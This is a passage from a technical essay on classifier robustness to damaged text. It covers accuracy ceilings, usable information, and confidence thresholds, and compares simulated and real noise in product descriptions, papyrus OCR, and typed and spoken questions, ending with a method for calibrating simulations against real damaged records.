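A must score at least 0.855 to keep 90% of its clean accuracy, so its threshold is 20%. B must score only 0.63, and its threshold is 30%. But A is more accurate at every level in the table, so the threshold has the same bias towards weak models as retention. A fixed accuracy requirement avoids this bias. If the requirement is 0.80, A still meets it with 30% of the words missing, while B falls short even on clean text.

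The tested levels of degradation should be closest together where the classifier's performance changes fastest. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026), which predicts a writer's first language from their English, scored its methods on the first 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words of each text and on the whole text. Many of the large gains came between 50 and 150 words. Testing only 50 words and the full text would not have shown where those gains occurred.

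### The limit for any classifier

Suppose a 20-character limit cuts 100 different records to "Samsung mobile phone". Sixty of the products are phone cases and 40 are phones. As with the cards and cords that both became "USB crd", a classifier can do no better than always choose the more common answer, here "case", which gives 60% accuracy.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole dataset. For each degraded text x′, the best answer is the class that most often goes with it, so the highest achievable accuracy is

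A* = E[ max_c P(c | x′) ]

Here c is a class and E is the average over degraded texts. The lowest achievable error, 1 − A*, is the Bayes error. If the test set contains another 900 records that are still identifiable after the damage, the highest achievable accuracy is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. A classifier with 82% accuracy has lost 4 points to missing information and 14 to its own weaknesses.

Damage can't raise this ceiling as long as it is independent of the label given the text. This means that once the clean text is fixed, the chance of each degraded version doesn't depend on the correct class. Anyone who has the clean text could then run the corruption operator on it and apply the best classifier for degraded text to the result. They would do exactly as well as someone who received only the degraded text, and might do better by using the clean text directly. In symbols, writing x for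 the clean text,

max_c P(c | x′) = max_c Σ_x P(x | x′) P(c | x) ≤ Σ_x P(x | x′) max_c P(c | x)

and averaging over x′ gives a right-hand side equal to the clean ceiling. Brom and Weigang prove a version of this for systems that may decline to answer, and trace the general result to the statisticians David Blackwell and Morris DeGroot.

The condition fails if the damage depends on the class, because missing text can then be a clue to the class. For example, if only sellers of phone cases leave the brand field blank, a blank field indicates a phone case. In Gholamian's study, the prompts given to GPT-4 named a category for each product, so the resulting damage may also break the condition.

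The result applies to the best possible classifier, but a particular classifier can still improve when text gets shorter, as Llama 2 did. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, explain the difference using encryption. An encrypted review still contains all its information about whether the writer liked the film, but a model that can't decrypt it can't use that information. Decrypting the review helps the model without adding information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this kind of processing as making existing information more usable, which is consistent with the rule that processing can't create information. Deleting a string of technical specifications might help a weak model in the same way.

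### Estimating the limit

Counting identical strings works for very short fields, but most longer descriptions appear only once in a test set. Each of these would seem to belong to one class with certainty, so the estimated ceiling would be close to 100% however bad the damage.

Human accuracy on degraded text gives another estimate of the ceiling, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on that text. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling is at least as high as the accuracy of any reader, human or model, and it can be much higher than human accuracy. Gholamian's annotators classified 72% of the combined-damage Icecat descriptions correctly, while GPT-4 with examples reached 96.0%. The trained classifier reached only 66.7%, so at least 29 points of its shortfall came from failing to use information that was still available, either in the text or through comparison with labelled products.

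Disagreement between readers can also indicate the limit. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies an estimate for two classes that averages, over all items, the share of readers who chose the less popular class. If six readers say "case" and four say "phone", that item contributes an error of 0.4. The estimate tends to be too low with few readers, and with only one it is always zero.

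A bigger problem is that readers' opinions may not match the true frequencies. Nearly everyone who reads "Samsung mobile phone" would say it is a phone, so the estimated error would be near zero, although 60 of the 100 products are phone cases. The estimate can also be too high. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of small images whose original labels were effectively assigned before the images were shrunk, while the extra labels came from people who saw only the shrunken versions. Those people disagreed so much that the estimated minimum error was higher than the error of an existing model, which is impossible for a true minimum.

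A retrained baseline is often more useful. The researcher applies the same operator to the training set, then trains and tests the same kind of model on damaged text. Suppose the original classifier scores 0.95 on clean text and 0.70 on damaged text, and the retrained one scores 0.88 on damaged text. Then 18 of the 25 lost points came from unfamiliarity with the damage. The other 7 may come from lost information or from something this kind of model can't learn.

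Ethayarajh and colleagues measure the same thing in bits. They train one model on the text and another on an empty input, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct class in new examples:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the average of −log₂ of the probability the empty-input model assigns to the correct class, and H(Y | X) is the same average for the model that reads the text. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. If H(Y | X) is 0.1 bits on clean text and 0.4 bits after retraining on truncated text, truncation has cut the usable information from 0.9 bits to 0.6. Unlike accuracy, usable information also falls when answers stay correct but become less certain.

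Brom and Weigang fine-tuned the Laya model on commands to a digital assistant, once with clean text and once with random noise in half of the training examples. On Portuguese test commands with typos, swapped words and missing accents, accuracy was 93.0% after clean training and 94.6% after noisy training, compared with 96.4% on clean text. Noisy training therefore prevented about half of the loss, without extra labels or a detectable drop in accuracy on clean text.

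### Product classification in 2024

Gholamian and colleagues compared a conventionally trained classifier with three large language models that are now well out of date. They trained the classifier, a fairly small language model called DeBERTaV3-base, on Icecat's full training set five times, with a different random starting point each time. The large models (Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) had no training on the task. They performed best when they had the same kind of help as the annotators, with search software adding five similar training descriptions and their classes to the prompt.

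This table gives weighted F1 on 5,000 Icecat products. The language models had five examples in the prompt. A dash marks a combination that Gholamian and colleagues left out to save money.

| Model | Clean | Abbreviated | Amputated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.8 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| Llama 2 | 95.9 | 80.6 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4 | 98.6 | – | – | 96.2 |

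DeBERTa did better than two of the three language models on clean text but worse than all three on damaged text. Abbreviation lowered its score by 22.0 points and amputation by 12.7. The larger drop from abbreviation makes sense because amputation leaves familiar words, which GPT-4 chose for their importance, while "brwn" may never have appeared in training. Llama 2 did better with combined damage than with abbreviation alone, probably because combined damage abbreviates only one of five remaining words.

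The measured loss depends on how F1 is averaged. DeBERTa's weighted F1 fell by 31% in relative terms, but its macro F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, fell by 53%, from 88.3 to 41.7. Even GPT-4, the most robust model, lost about 8 points of macro F1, from 92.8 to 84.9.

On WDC-222, the harder test set, degradation lowered DeBERTa's score from 72.9 to 46.0 and GPT-4's from 94.4 to 92.1. DeBERTa was trained only on Icecat, so it was already at a disadvantage before the data was degraded.

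The gap in robustness is large, but the experiment can't show what caused it:

- **Clean-only training.** A version of DeBERTa retrained on damaged text might have closed much of the gap.
- **Retrieved examples.** The search software did part of the classification by finding similar products. A simple vote among the five retrieved labels would have shown how large a part. Retrieval doesn't explain GPT-4's small drop, though, because GPT-4 lost even less without examples.
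- **The source of the damage.** GPT-4 wrote the degraded text that it then classified.
- **Uneven reporting.** The relative drops that Gholamian and colleagues highlight for the language models come from prompts that also warned about the damage. For Llama 2 on Icecat, the drop is 3.4% with the warning and 6.6% without it.

### Does a warning help?

The warning was one sentence in the prompt saying that parts of the description might have been abbreviated or amputated. Gholamian and colleagues expected it to help the models reason about what was missing, and they conclude that it did, but their weighted F1 scores for combined damage are less consistent than that conclusion suggests.

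| Model | Examples | Icecat, no warning | Icecat, warning | WDC-222, no warning | WDC-222, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 42.0 | 54.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 | Five | 89.6 | 92.6 | 64.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five | 93.4 | 94.2 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | None | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4 | Five | 96.2 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

Only Llama 2 improved much. GPT-4's score with examples stayed the same to one decimal place, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse on WDC-222. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance, because each language model ran only once.

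Llama 2's gain may have little to do with damage. With the warning and no examples, it scored 54.7 on damaged Icecat descriptions, compared with 36.9 on clean ones without the warning. Gholamian and colleagues say that small changes to the prompt noticeably changed this model's results, so any extra sentence might have helped. Running the clean test with the same warning would have shown whether the gain depended on damage.

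### Nine kinds of damage on Flipkart

Gupta, Giri and Talur's Amazon study, published in September 2026, covers more kinds of damage and newer models. It uses 17,847 Flipkart product listings in 351 classes, with about 12,300 for training and 3,800 for testing. The researchers fine-tuned two fairly small language models, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, on the clean training set.

They compared these with their own method, which leaves the language model Qwen3-32B unchanged and adds information to its prompt. They first run the model on the training products and record which pairs of classes it confuses. A language model then writes a rule for telling each frequently confused pair apart. For a new product, the system retrieves the ten most similar class names and adds the class most often confused with each. It then puts the relevant rules in the prompt, and Qwen3-32B picks the final class.

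On clean text, the fine-tuned models had higher macro F1 scores (80.0 for ModernBERT and 81.7 for RoBERTa) than the Qwen3 method (76.7). The table shows how many points each lost when the test descriptions were damaged.

| Damage | Setting | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Qwen3 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | 5% of words | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Spelling errors | 10% rate | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped words | 20% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
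| Deleted words | 15% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Inserted words | 20% | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Substituted words | 15% | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| Translation to German and back | Whole text | 22 | 11 | 2 |
| Light spelling, keyboard and deletion errors | Mixed | 9.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Shortening | First 4–8 title tokens | 57 | 43 | 18 |

Keyboard and spelling errors lowered scores by 1 to 5 points, while shortening lowered them by 18 to 57. After shortening, ModernBERT kept 29% of its clean score, RoBERTa 47% and the Qwen3 method 77%. Typos and shortening were not tested at comparable severity, because the typo settings were very mild and shortening can remove most of a long title.

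Shortening also has a large effect on the averages. Gupta and colleagues report mean losses over the nine tests of 17 points for ModernBERT, 9 for RoBERTa and 5 for the Qwen3 method. Without shortening, the means are 12.4, 5.1 and 3.3. The order is the same, but the gap between RoBERTa and Qwen3 shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9. The second set of figures is more relevant to a company whose fields are long enough to avoid shortening.

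The Qwen3 method loses fewer points than RoBERTa when the text is damaged, but it usually still scores lower. Subtracting each loss from the clean score puts RoBERTa ahead in seven of the nine damaged tests. The Qwen3 method scores higher only on back-translation, by 4 points, and on shortening, by 20. Their averages over all nine tests are nearly equal, at 72.4 for RoBERTa and 71.8 for Qwen3. The choice depends mainly on how often descriptions are severely shortened. Prompt length and response time matter too, because the extra classes and rules lengthen the average Flipkart prompt from 1,344 tokens to 7,139 and roughly double the response time.

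Some of the lost points may come from labels that degradation has made wrong. Word substitution uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context, so it could replace "shirt" with "dress". If that changes what the product is, the original label is wrong. On shortened titles, the Qwen3 method scored 58.7 using the remaining words, the class names and the rules, so ModernBERT's 23.0 is far below what was possible. Retraining ModernBERT on shortened titles would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with short inputs.

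Retention also made a weak model look good when Gupta and colleagues reduced the amount of training data. Trained on a tenth of the data, RoBERTa scored 31.8 on clean text and averaged 29.2 on the nine damaged sets, a retention of 92%. With all the data, its retention was lower, at 89%, but its average damaged score was 72.4. The Qwen3 method needed far fewer examples and scored 70.2 on clean text with a tenth of the data. It also scored higher than RoBERTa when a random 20% of the training labels were wrong, at 72.1 compared with 61.0.

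### Whether a good clean score predicts robustness

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, offer some support for skipping these tests and choosing the model with the best clean score. They ran nine language models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, using 24 versions of every prompt with changes such as paraphrasing and added random characters. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. A model's ordinary score on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure, and they conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

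The Icecat and Flipkart results don't follow that pattern. DeBERTa had a higher clean score than Llama 2 with examples but lost nearly five times as many points under combined damage. The two fine-tuned Flipkart models had the best clean scores and the largest average losses. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model's high score can depend on patterns specific to clean text, whereas Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested general-purpose models. They also changed the text only in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and they say their conclusions may not extend to other kinds of changes. Even on the easiest dataset, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the models answered between 6% and 19% of the examples inconsistently.

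### Confidence thresholds on noisy text

Many systems let a classifier decide alone only when it is confident, and send other cases to a person. The developer sets a confidence threshold τ so that the automatic decisions meet a target, for example

P(correct | confidence ≥ τ) ≥ 0.95

Brom and Weigang tested whether a threshold set on clean text keeps this promise when the text is noisy.

The obvious method is to take labelled examples and choose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers are right. This leaves no margin for chance. Where the threshold made a difference, accuracy on clean text fell below the target in roughly 40% to 50% of trials. Brom and Weigang therefore focus on more cautious rules. One of them requires a 95% probability that the true accuracy exceeds the target. If 192 of 200 accepted answers are right, the observed accuracy is 96%, but the rule's lower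 bound is only about 93%, so the threshold fails. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 58 accepted answers to pass the rule for a 95% target.

They drew 1,000 random samples of clean commands, set a threshold on each sample, and applied it to other commands, both clean and noisy. The noisy versions had typos in 10% of the words, as well as swapped words, missing accents and missing punctuation. Besides Laya, they tested Jev 1.13, a closed model that also picks from a list of options. The last two columns show how often accuracy on the accepted answers fell below 95%.

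| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
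| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Nearly every threshold failed even though the fine-tuned model kept about 96.5% of its clean accuracy in both languages, so measuring retention alone would not have revealed the failures.

The failure rates sound worse than they are because they show how often accuracy fell below the promised 95%, not how far below. The fine-tuned model was more than 95% accurate on clean text before any filtering, so a threshold could accept almost every answer and still meet the target there. In a related clean-text test in Portuguese, the cautious rule accepted 999 of every 1,000 commands. If it accepted a similar share here, the accepted answers were about 94% accurate on noisy text, roughly one point below the target. That would still break a company's promise of 95% accuracy to its customers, but a higher threshold might have brought accuracy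 back to that level.

A stricter rule, Learn then Test, didn't prevent the failures. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the new text comes from the same source as the examples used to set the threshold. Typing errors break that condition, and so can much smaller changes. When Brom and Weigang tried new clean Portuguese commands, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and Learn then Test fell short of a promised 99% in 30% of trials.

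They recommend setting thresholds on examples that resemble the incoming text, including its noise. If labelled noisy text is scarce, a developer can run a corruption operator on clean labelled examples and set the threshold on the result. The guarantee then holds only for the kind of noise the operator produces.

When text has lost its identifying information, no confidence threshold can separate correct predictions from wrong ones. A deterministic classifier gives the same confidence to all 100 records reading "Samsung mobile phone", so the system must either accept them all, with at most 60% accuracy, or send them all to a person, who will need more information than the 20 characters in the field.

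## How well simulated damage predicts real damage

The losses measured on Icecat and Flipkart came from damage that software added. Testing whether real damage would lower a classifier's performance as much requires real damaged text, a clean version of the same text and the correct label. Published papyri have all three, because photographs, scholarly editions and classifications of them exist. Repushko and Chepel used papyri to check their simulated handwriting-recognition errors against real ones.

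### Papyri and their synthetic twins

They ran their own recogniser, Anagnostes, on photographs of 373 papyri that were not in its training data. Its character error rate (CER) ranged from 1.2% to 49.7%, with a median of 22.1%. For each papyrus, they counted the edits separating the recogniser's output from the edition. They then made the same number of scattered edits to the clean text of the same lines, using the exact-CER algorithm described earlier. They made five of these synthetic versions for each papyrus.

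A papyrus and its twins have the same length, date, type and number of errors, so any difference in score must come from which errors occur and where. Comparing real transcriptions at a CER of 20% with unrelated texts damaged to 20% would have been much easier but misleading, because the papyri that a recogniser reads badly tend to be damaged, cursive and short, and short texts are harder to classify even when clean. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because differences between papyri cancel out.

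The table gives macro F1 for sorting 220 of the papyri into four document types. All four classifiers learned from clean editions.

| Classifier | Clean text | Real output | Synthetic twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of letter sequences | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| fastText | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.434 |
| ByT5-small | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.384 |
| Character network | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.580 |

The classifier that scored best on clean text kept 96% of that score on real output and 58% on the simulated twins. Someone who tested only on the twins would have rejected a system that works well. They might also have chosen the wrong replacement, because the character network ranked first on the twins and last on real output. The character network's scores on the two differed by only 0.07, and the confidence interval for that difference reached zero.

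Dating followed the same pattern, with the best model's average error rising from 39 years on clean text to 66 on real output and 101 on the twins. But when the task was to tell documents from literary works, only the classifier that counts letter sequences did clearly worse on the twins (0.880) than on real output (0.936). The other three showed no clear difference. The evidence for that task is spread over the whole text, so scattered errors do little harm.

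The gap also depends on severity. On papyri with a CER between 20% and 50%, the best document-type classifier kept 93% of its clean score on real output but only 34% on the simulated twins. Below 10%, neither classification nor dating showed a clear difference, but no group in either task had more than 22 papyri, which is too few to rule one out.

### Why the real errors did less harm

Repushko and Chepel believe that real errors harm classification less than simulated ones because they come in runs and leave the text between them intact. In the real output, 75% of errors were next to another error, and a quarter belonged to runs of five or more. As a result, 60% of the four-letter sequences in the editions survived, compared with 37% in their simulated twins.

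The twins were an extreme comparison, because the algorithm never edits two adjacent letters. If errors fell independently on 22% of letters, about 39% of the errors would be next to at least one other error (1 − 0.78²), so ordinary random noise would have been somewhat closer to the real output than the twins were.

Clustering may not explain the whole difference. Deletions made up 35% of the real edits and 20% of the simulated ones, and real errors were concentrated beside gaps in the papyrus, where text was already missing. Scattering the recogniser's edits without changing their types would show how much of the difference comes from placement alone.

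Clustering could instead make damage to a product description more harmful. A papyrus in the document-type test has hundreds of letters, so losing one phrase leaves plenty of others. The phone-case description has only seven words, and losing a run of neighbouring words is more likely than scattered losses to remove both "case" and "Cover". The papyrus result therefore doesn't show that simulated damage is always too harsh.

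### The lines that went missing

The comparison leaves out the text that Anagnostes read worst. The recogniser missed some lines and read others too badly for them to be matched to the edition. These lost lines made up a median of 11% of each papyrus, and Repushko and Chepel excluded them from the clean text, the real output and the twins. Anyone using the recogniser would have to deal with lost lines as well as wrong letters.

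A separate simulation suggests that lost lines do little harm to classification. Removing a random 30% of lines from clean text lowered the best document-type score from 0.909 to 0.881, about as much as a CER of 10% did, and the documentary-or-literary score from 0.898 to 0.885. The harm to search was greater, because a search can't match a phrase in a missing line. The share of relevant texts that the best search method placed in its top 20 fell from 100% to 82%. But real losses are unlikely to be random. If faded opening lines disappear most often, and those lines hold the greeting that identifies a letter, classification scores could fall further.

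The study was also limited to one recogniser, and only 459 of the 1,009 papyri attempted had usable images. Published papyri are often longer and better preserved than the unpublished fragments the recogniser is meant for. Repushko and Chepel also chose their line detector and some of the rules for including papyri after seeing first results. They repeated the main comparison without those choices, and the large differences remained.

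### Typing and speech

For modern text, *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) compared real and simulated errors in 1,190 questions. The systems had to find each answer in a passage, and F1 measured how well the words of their answer matched the correct one. The real typing errors came from three people who retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing. The simulation replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in about a quarter of the words. The real speech errors came from people reading the questions aloud to speech recognition software, and the simulation used a synthetic voice instead.

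The losses in this table are averages over four systems.

| Errors | Wrong words per 100 | F1 points lost | Points lost per 10 wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, simulated | 23.9 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Typing, real | 7.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Speech, simulated | 16.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Speech, real | 30.7 | 13.9 | 4.5 |

Simulated typing did more than four times as much damage as real typing, mostly because it contained three times as many wrong words. With simulated speech, the recogniser made only about half as many mistakes as it did with people, because a synthetic voice is clear and has no background noise.

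The last column assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of errors. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) found roughly this pattern in tasks such as translation and finding names, with up to 30% of words edited. It also concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. The papyrus result doesn't contradict this, because the twins differed from the real output mainly in where the errors fell.

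Sperduti and Moreo report in their survey that synthetic misspellings were slightly more harmful on average than real ones in NoiseQA. Across the three tests, on typed, spoken and translated questions, the average loss was 7.0 points with simulated errors and 6.8 with real ones. The survey's statement is correct but not very informative, because the simulations greatly overstated the damage for typing and greatly understated it for speech, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

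The survey describes two other comparisons in which simulated errors did more harm than real ones. In a 2018 translation study, random misspellings hurt more than misspellings taken from lists of mistakes people had made. In a 2007 study, text classifiers performed better on real call-centre logs, emails and text messages than on text with artificial errors. The suggested reason is that real users repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes, which a classifier can learn. But the artificial errors in that study were in news stories and newsgroup posts, so the texts differed as well as the errors.

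The four question-answering systems ranked in the same order on real and simulated errors of each kind, and Ravichander and colleagues suggest using synthetic tests to choose between models when real data is hard to collect. But this can lead to the wrong choice, as the character network's fall from first place to last on the papyri shows.

### When a simulation is too gentle

As with blank fields, simulated damage can have the right overall rate and still fall on the wrong records. Suppose a test set has 500 phones and 500 phone cases, and a classifier answers "phone" unless the description contains "case" or "cover". A limit on field length truncates 200 of the descriptions. Truncated descriptions of cases lose those words, so the classifier mislabels them as phones, while truncated descriptions of phones are still classified correctly. If the 200 are a random selection, about 100 are cases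 and accuracy is about 90%. If all 200 are cases, because sellers of cases begin with a long list of compatible phones, accuracy is 80%. If all 200 are phones, accuracy is 100%.

When missing data depends on the class, a uniform simulation can be too gentle or too harsh. The papyrus twins don't test for this, because each twin copies the error count of its own papyrus and so preserves any link between document type and legibility. The study's main simulations, however, gave every document the same error rate, which Repushko and Chepel list as a limitation.

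A simulation is also too mild if it leaves out a whole kind of damage. Speech recognisers typically omit punctuation, and in NoiseQA, removing it from otherwise perfect questions lowered the language model BERT's score by 5.1 points. An operator that only swapped similar-sounding words would not reproduce this loss.

### Training on simulated damage

A second test of realism is to train a classifier on simulated damage, which should improve its performance on real damaged text if the two kinds of damage are similar. In the first version of Repushko and Chepel's study, the retrained models improved on synthetic noise, but on real output none beat the same model trained on clean text. Repushko and Chepel give no figures for that comparison, so the retrained models may have been slightly worse or much worse. The best document-type classifier had little to regain, since it had lost only 0.038.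 Dating had plenty of room for improvement, but retraining didn't help there either.

Results from an Amazon study, *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), suggest the opposite. The researchers trained BERT to recognise what a user wants and to pick out details such as cities and times. For some tests, trained staff rewrote requests with abbreviations, synonyms or paraphrases. The researchers made the same kinds of changes to the training examples automatically, for example by removing the vowels from words.

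This table shows what the simulated abbreviations did for requests that people had abbreviated.

| Requests | Measure | Clean training | With simulated abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (ATIS) | Accuracy on the user's aim | 86.5 | 88.9 |
| Flights (ATIS) | F1 on details | 75.9 | 89.1 |
| Voice commands (Snips) | Accuracy on the user's aim | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Voice commands (Snips) | F1 on details | 85.2 | 94.8 |

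The gains on details are large, but the accuracy gain on flights is only two or three requests out of 99, and the model still scores well below the 96.6% it reached on clean versions of those requests. Krone and colleagues think this is because the simulated training data contained only 40% of the abbreviations in the flight test, compared with 74% of those in the voice commands. A list of abbreviations from real flight enquiries might have closed more of the gap.

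The human-written test only approximates real noise. The staff added abbreviations when asked, and the researchers dropped any request they couldn't find a sensible way to change. A customer in a hurry might abbreviate differently or make several mistakes at once.

A gain from retraining also doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021), a later version of the Amazon study, compared training on different kinds of noise. Training on the same kind of noise as in the test gave the best result in only 5 of 26 cases. For example, training on automatic paraphrases raised accuracy on flight requests with synonyms from 76.8% to 91.8%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the earlier version reported a starting accuracy of 57.6% on the same test.

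In NoiseQA, training on simulated errors raised BERT's F1 on real speech by 8.8 points, from 67.1 to 75.9. Just adding a question mark to the end of each transcribed question raised it by 6.5 points, so much of what BERT learned from the simulated errors may have been how to handle missing punctuation. Training on simulated speech errors also helped with real typing errors more than training on simulated typing errors did.

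Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change only the kind of simulated noise. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) trains a model to correct scanned documents that mix the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Many of the errors are letters from the wrong alphabet that look identical on the page. After training on random visual noise, the model raised the character error rate (CER) of real documents from 5.8% to 6.2%. After training on confusions between lookalike letters, it lowered the CER to 4.9%. *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) reports a CER of 5.65% for an English handwriting corrector trained on confusions typical of joined-up writing, such as "rn" for "m", compared with 6.35% after training on random errors. These systems correct text instead of classifying it, but their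 results show that the kind of simulated noise can determine whether training helps.

Ochilov and colleagues got their best result, 3.7%, with error frequencies counted from 359 real mistakes. They took those mistakes from the same documents they used for the final test, which gave the simulation an unfair advantage. They also changed other parts of the system at the same time.

Retraining also helped in de la Selle's study of Latin and Greek sentences, but the damage in those tests was simulated too, so the study can't show how well simulated damage predicts real damage.

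### Repairs that worked on simulated noise

Tests of repair software can be misleading in the same way. Ochilov and colleagues tested a rule-based corrector that restored 99.3% of the wrong-alphabet letters in simulated text but, using the same rules, 7.2% of those in real scans.

Hassan and colleagues tested a spelling corrector on medical abstracts damaged by their mild simulation. The noise had lowered a simple word-based classifier's macro F1 by only 0.008, and the corrector recovered 0.006, which they report as about 80% of the loss. The confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.0001 to 0.0122, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

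Hassan and colleagues also tried the corrector on 103 real abstracts that software had extracted from published papers, and found no clear gain. This time the classifier was BioBERT, a language model trained on medical text. They conclude that BioBERT already copes with mild errors. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the noise and the classifier. It also had no clean versions of the abstracts, so it is unknown how much accuracy the corrector could have recovered. Running the simple classifier on the same abstracts would have helped to show whether the noise or the classifier explained the result.

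### Calibrating a simulation

The studies above suggest that a company can check whether to trust its own simulation by using a few hundred real damaged records, each with a clean version and a label. A customs broker, for example, could match the descriptions that senders typed to the catalogue entries for the same products.

1. Collect the pairs at random, and count the records that nobody can match to a product. An entry such as "not available" has no clean version, so it will drop out of the comparison just as the unreadable lines did in the papyrus study. The broker should report the share of these records separately.
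2. Divide the pairs into a fitting set and a checking set. All the records from one sender should go into the same set, because otherwise the simulation can copy that sender's habits and appear more accurate than it is.
3. Align each damaged record in the fitting set with its clean version and measure the damage.
4. Set the operators to reproduce those measurements.
5. Apply the operators to the clean records in the checking set, several times with different random draws, and compare the classifier's scores with its scores on the real damaged versions.

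The measurements in step 3 should cover more than the average error rate. The examples here are invented.

| Measurement | Example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each fault | Senders abbreviate 12% of words and misspell 5% | The chance of each change |
| Spread between records | Half have no fault and a tenth have four or more | A different rate for each record |
| Length | Many records stop at exactly 25 characters | The point of truncation |
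| Clustering | 60% of wrong letters are next to another | The length of error runs |
| Faults that occur together | Records with abbreviations often lack a brand | The correlation between operators |
| Link to class | Cases lose their last word twice as often as phones | Separate rates for groups of classes |

Náplava and colleagues built KaziText, a tool that uses texts people have corrected to estimate how often each type of error occurs and how much the error rate varies between sentences. It keeps separate estimates for training and testing. Using error rates estimated from other writers' texts is risky because the rates differ widely between groups. Náplava and colleagues found errors in 4.7% of words in essays by native English-speaking students and 22.1% in essays by people learning Czech.

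A few hundred pairs are too few to estimate separate rates for each of Icecat's 370 classes. The broker would have to group similar classes, such as all accessories, and accept a rough estimate for each group. The small number of pairs is also why simulation remains useful after the real pairs exist. The broker can use the pairs to check whether the operators are realistic, then apply the operators to the whole labelled test set.

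Step 5 works best as two comparisons. In the first, each simulated record gets the same number of changes as its real counterpart, as with the papyrus twins. A difference in scores then points to the kind or placement of the damage. In the second, the operators' own rates set the number of changes. If simulated and real scores agree in the first comparison but not in the second, the rates are wrong, which was the main problem with simulated typing in NoiseQA.

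Suppose the checking set has 300 records. The classifier gets 24 of them right in the real version and wrong in the simulated one, and 9 the other way round. Its accuracy is therefore 5 points higher on real damage. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of records, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points for the gap between simulated and real damage. The simulation is too harsh, though perhaps only slightly. The standard error formula treats records as independent, so if a few senders supplied most of them, the true uncertainty is larger.

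A comparison can fail to find a difference without showing agreement, as with the small groups of cleanly read papyri. The broker should decide beforehand how large an error would matter, say 3 points, and require the whole interval for the difference in scores to lie within 3 points of zero. If the real and simulated versions give different outcomes on 11% of records, as here, that takes about 470 records even when the two scores are identical.

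The check should include every type of classifier under consideration, since the character network alone would have made the papyrus simulation look fairly accurate. It should also compare scores class by class. Ratings of how natural the damage looks can't replace this check. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), judges mostly found keyboard-based typos more natural than random ones, but a natural-looking typo can still be in the wrong word or occur too often.

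If the scores disagree, the broker can adjust the operators and try again, but needs fresh pairs for the final check. Repeatedly adjusting the operators against the same 300 records would eventually make the scores agree on those records, but perhaps not on others. The broker also needs new pairs after a change to a new scanner, a longer database field or a different group of senders, because the old pairs show damage that no longer occurs.
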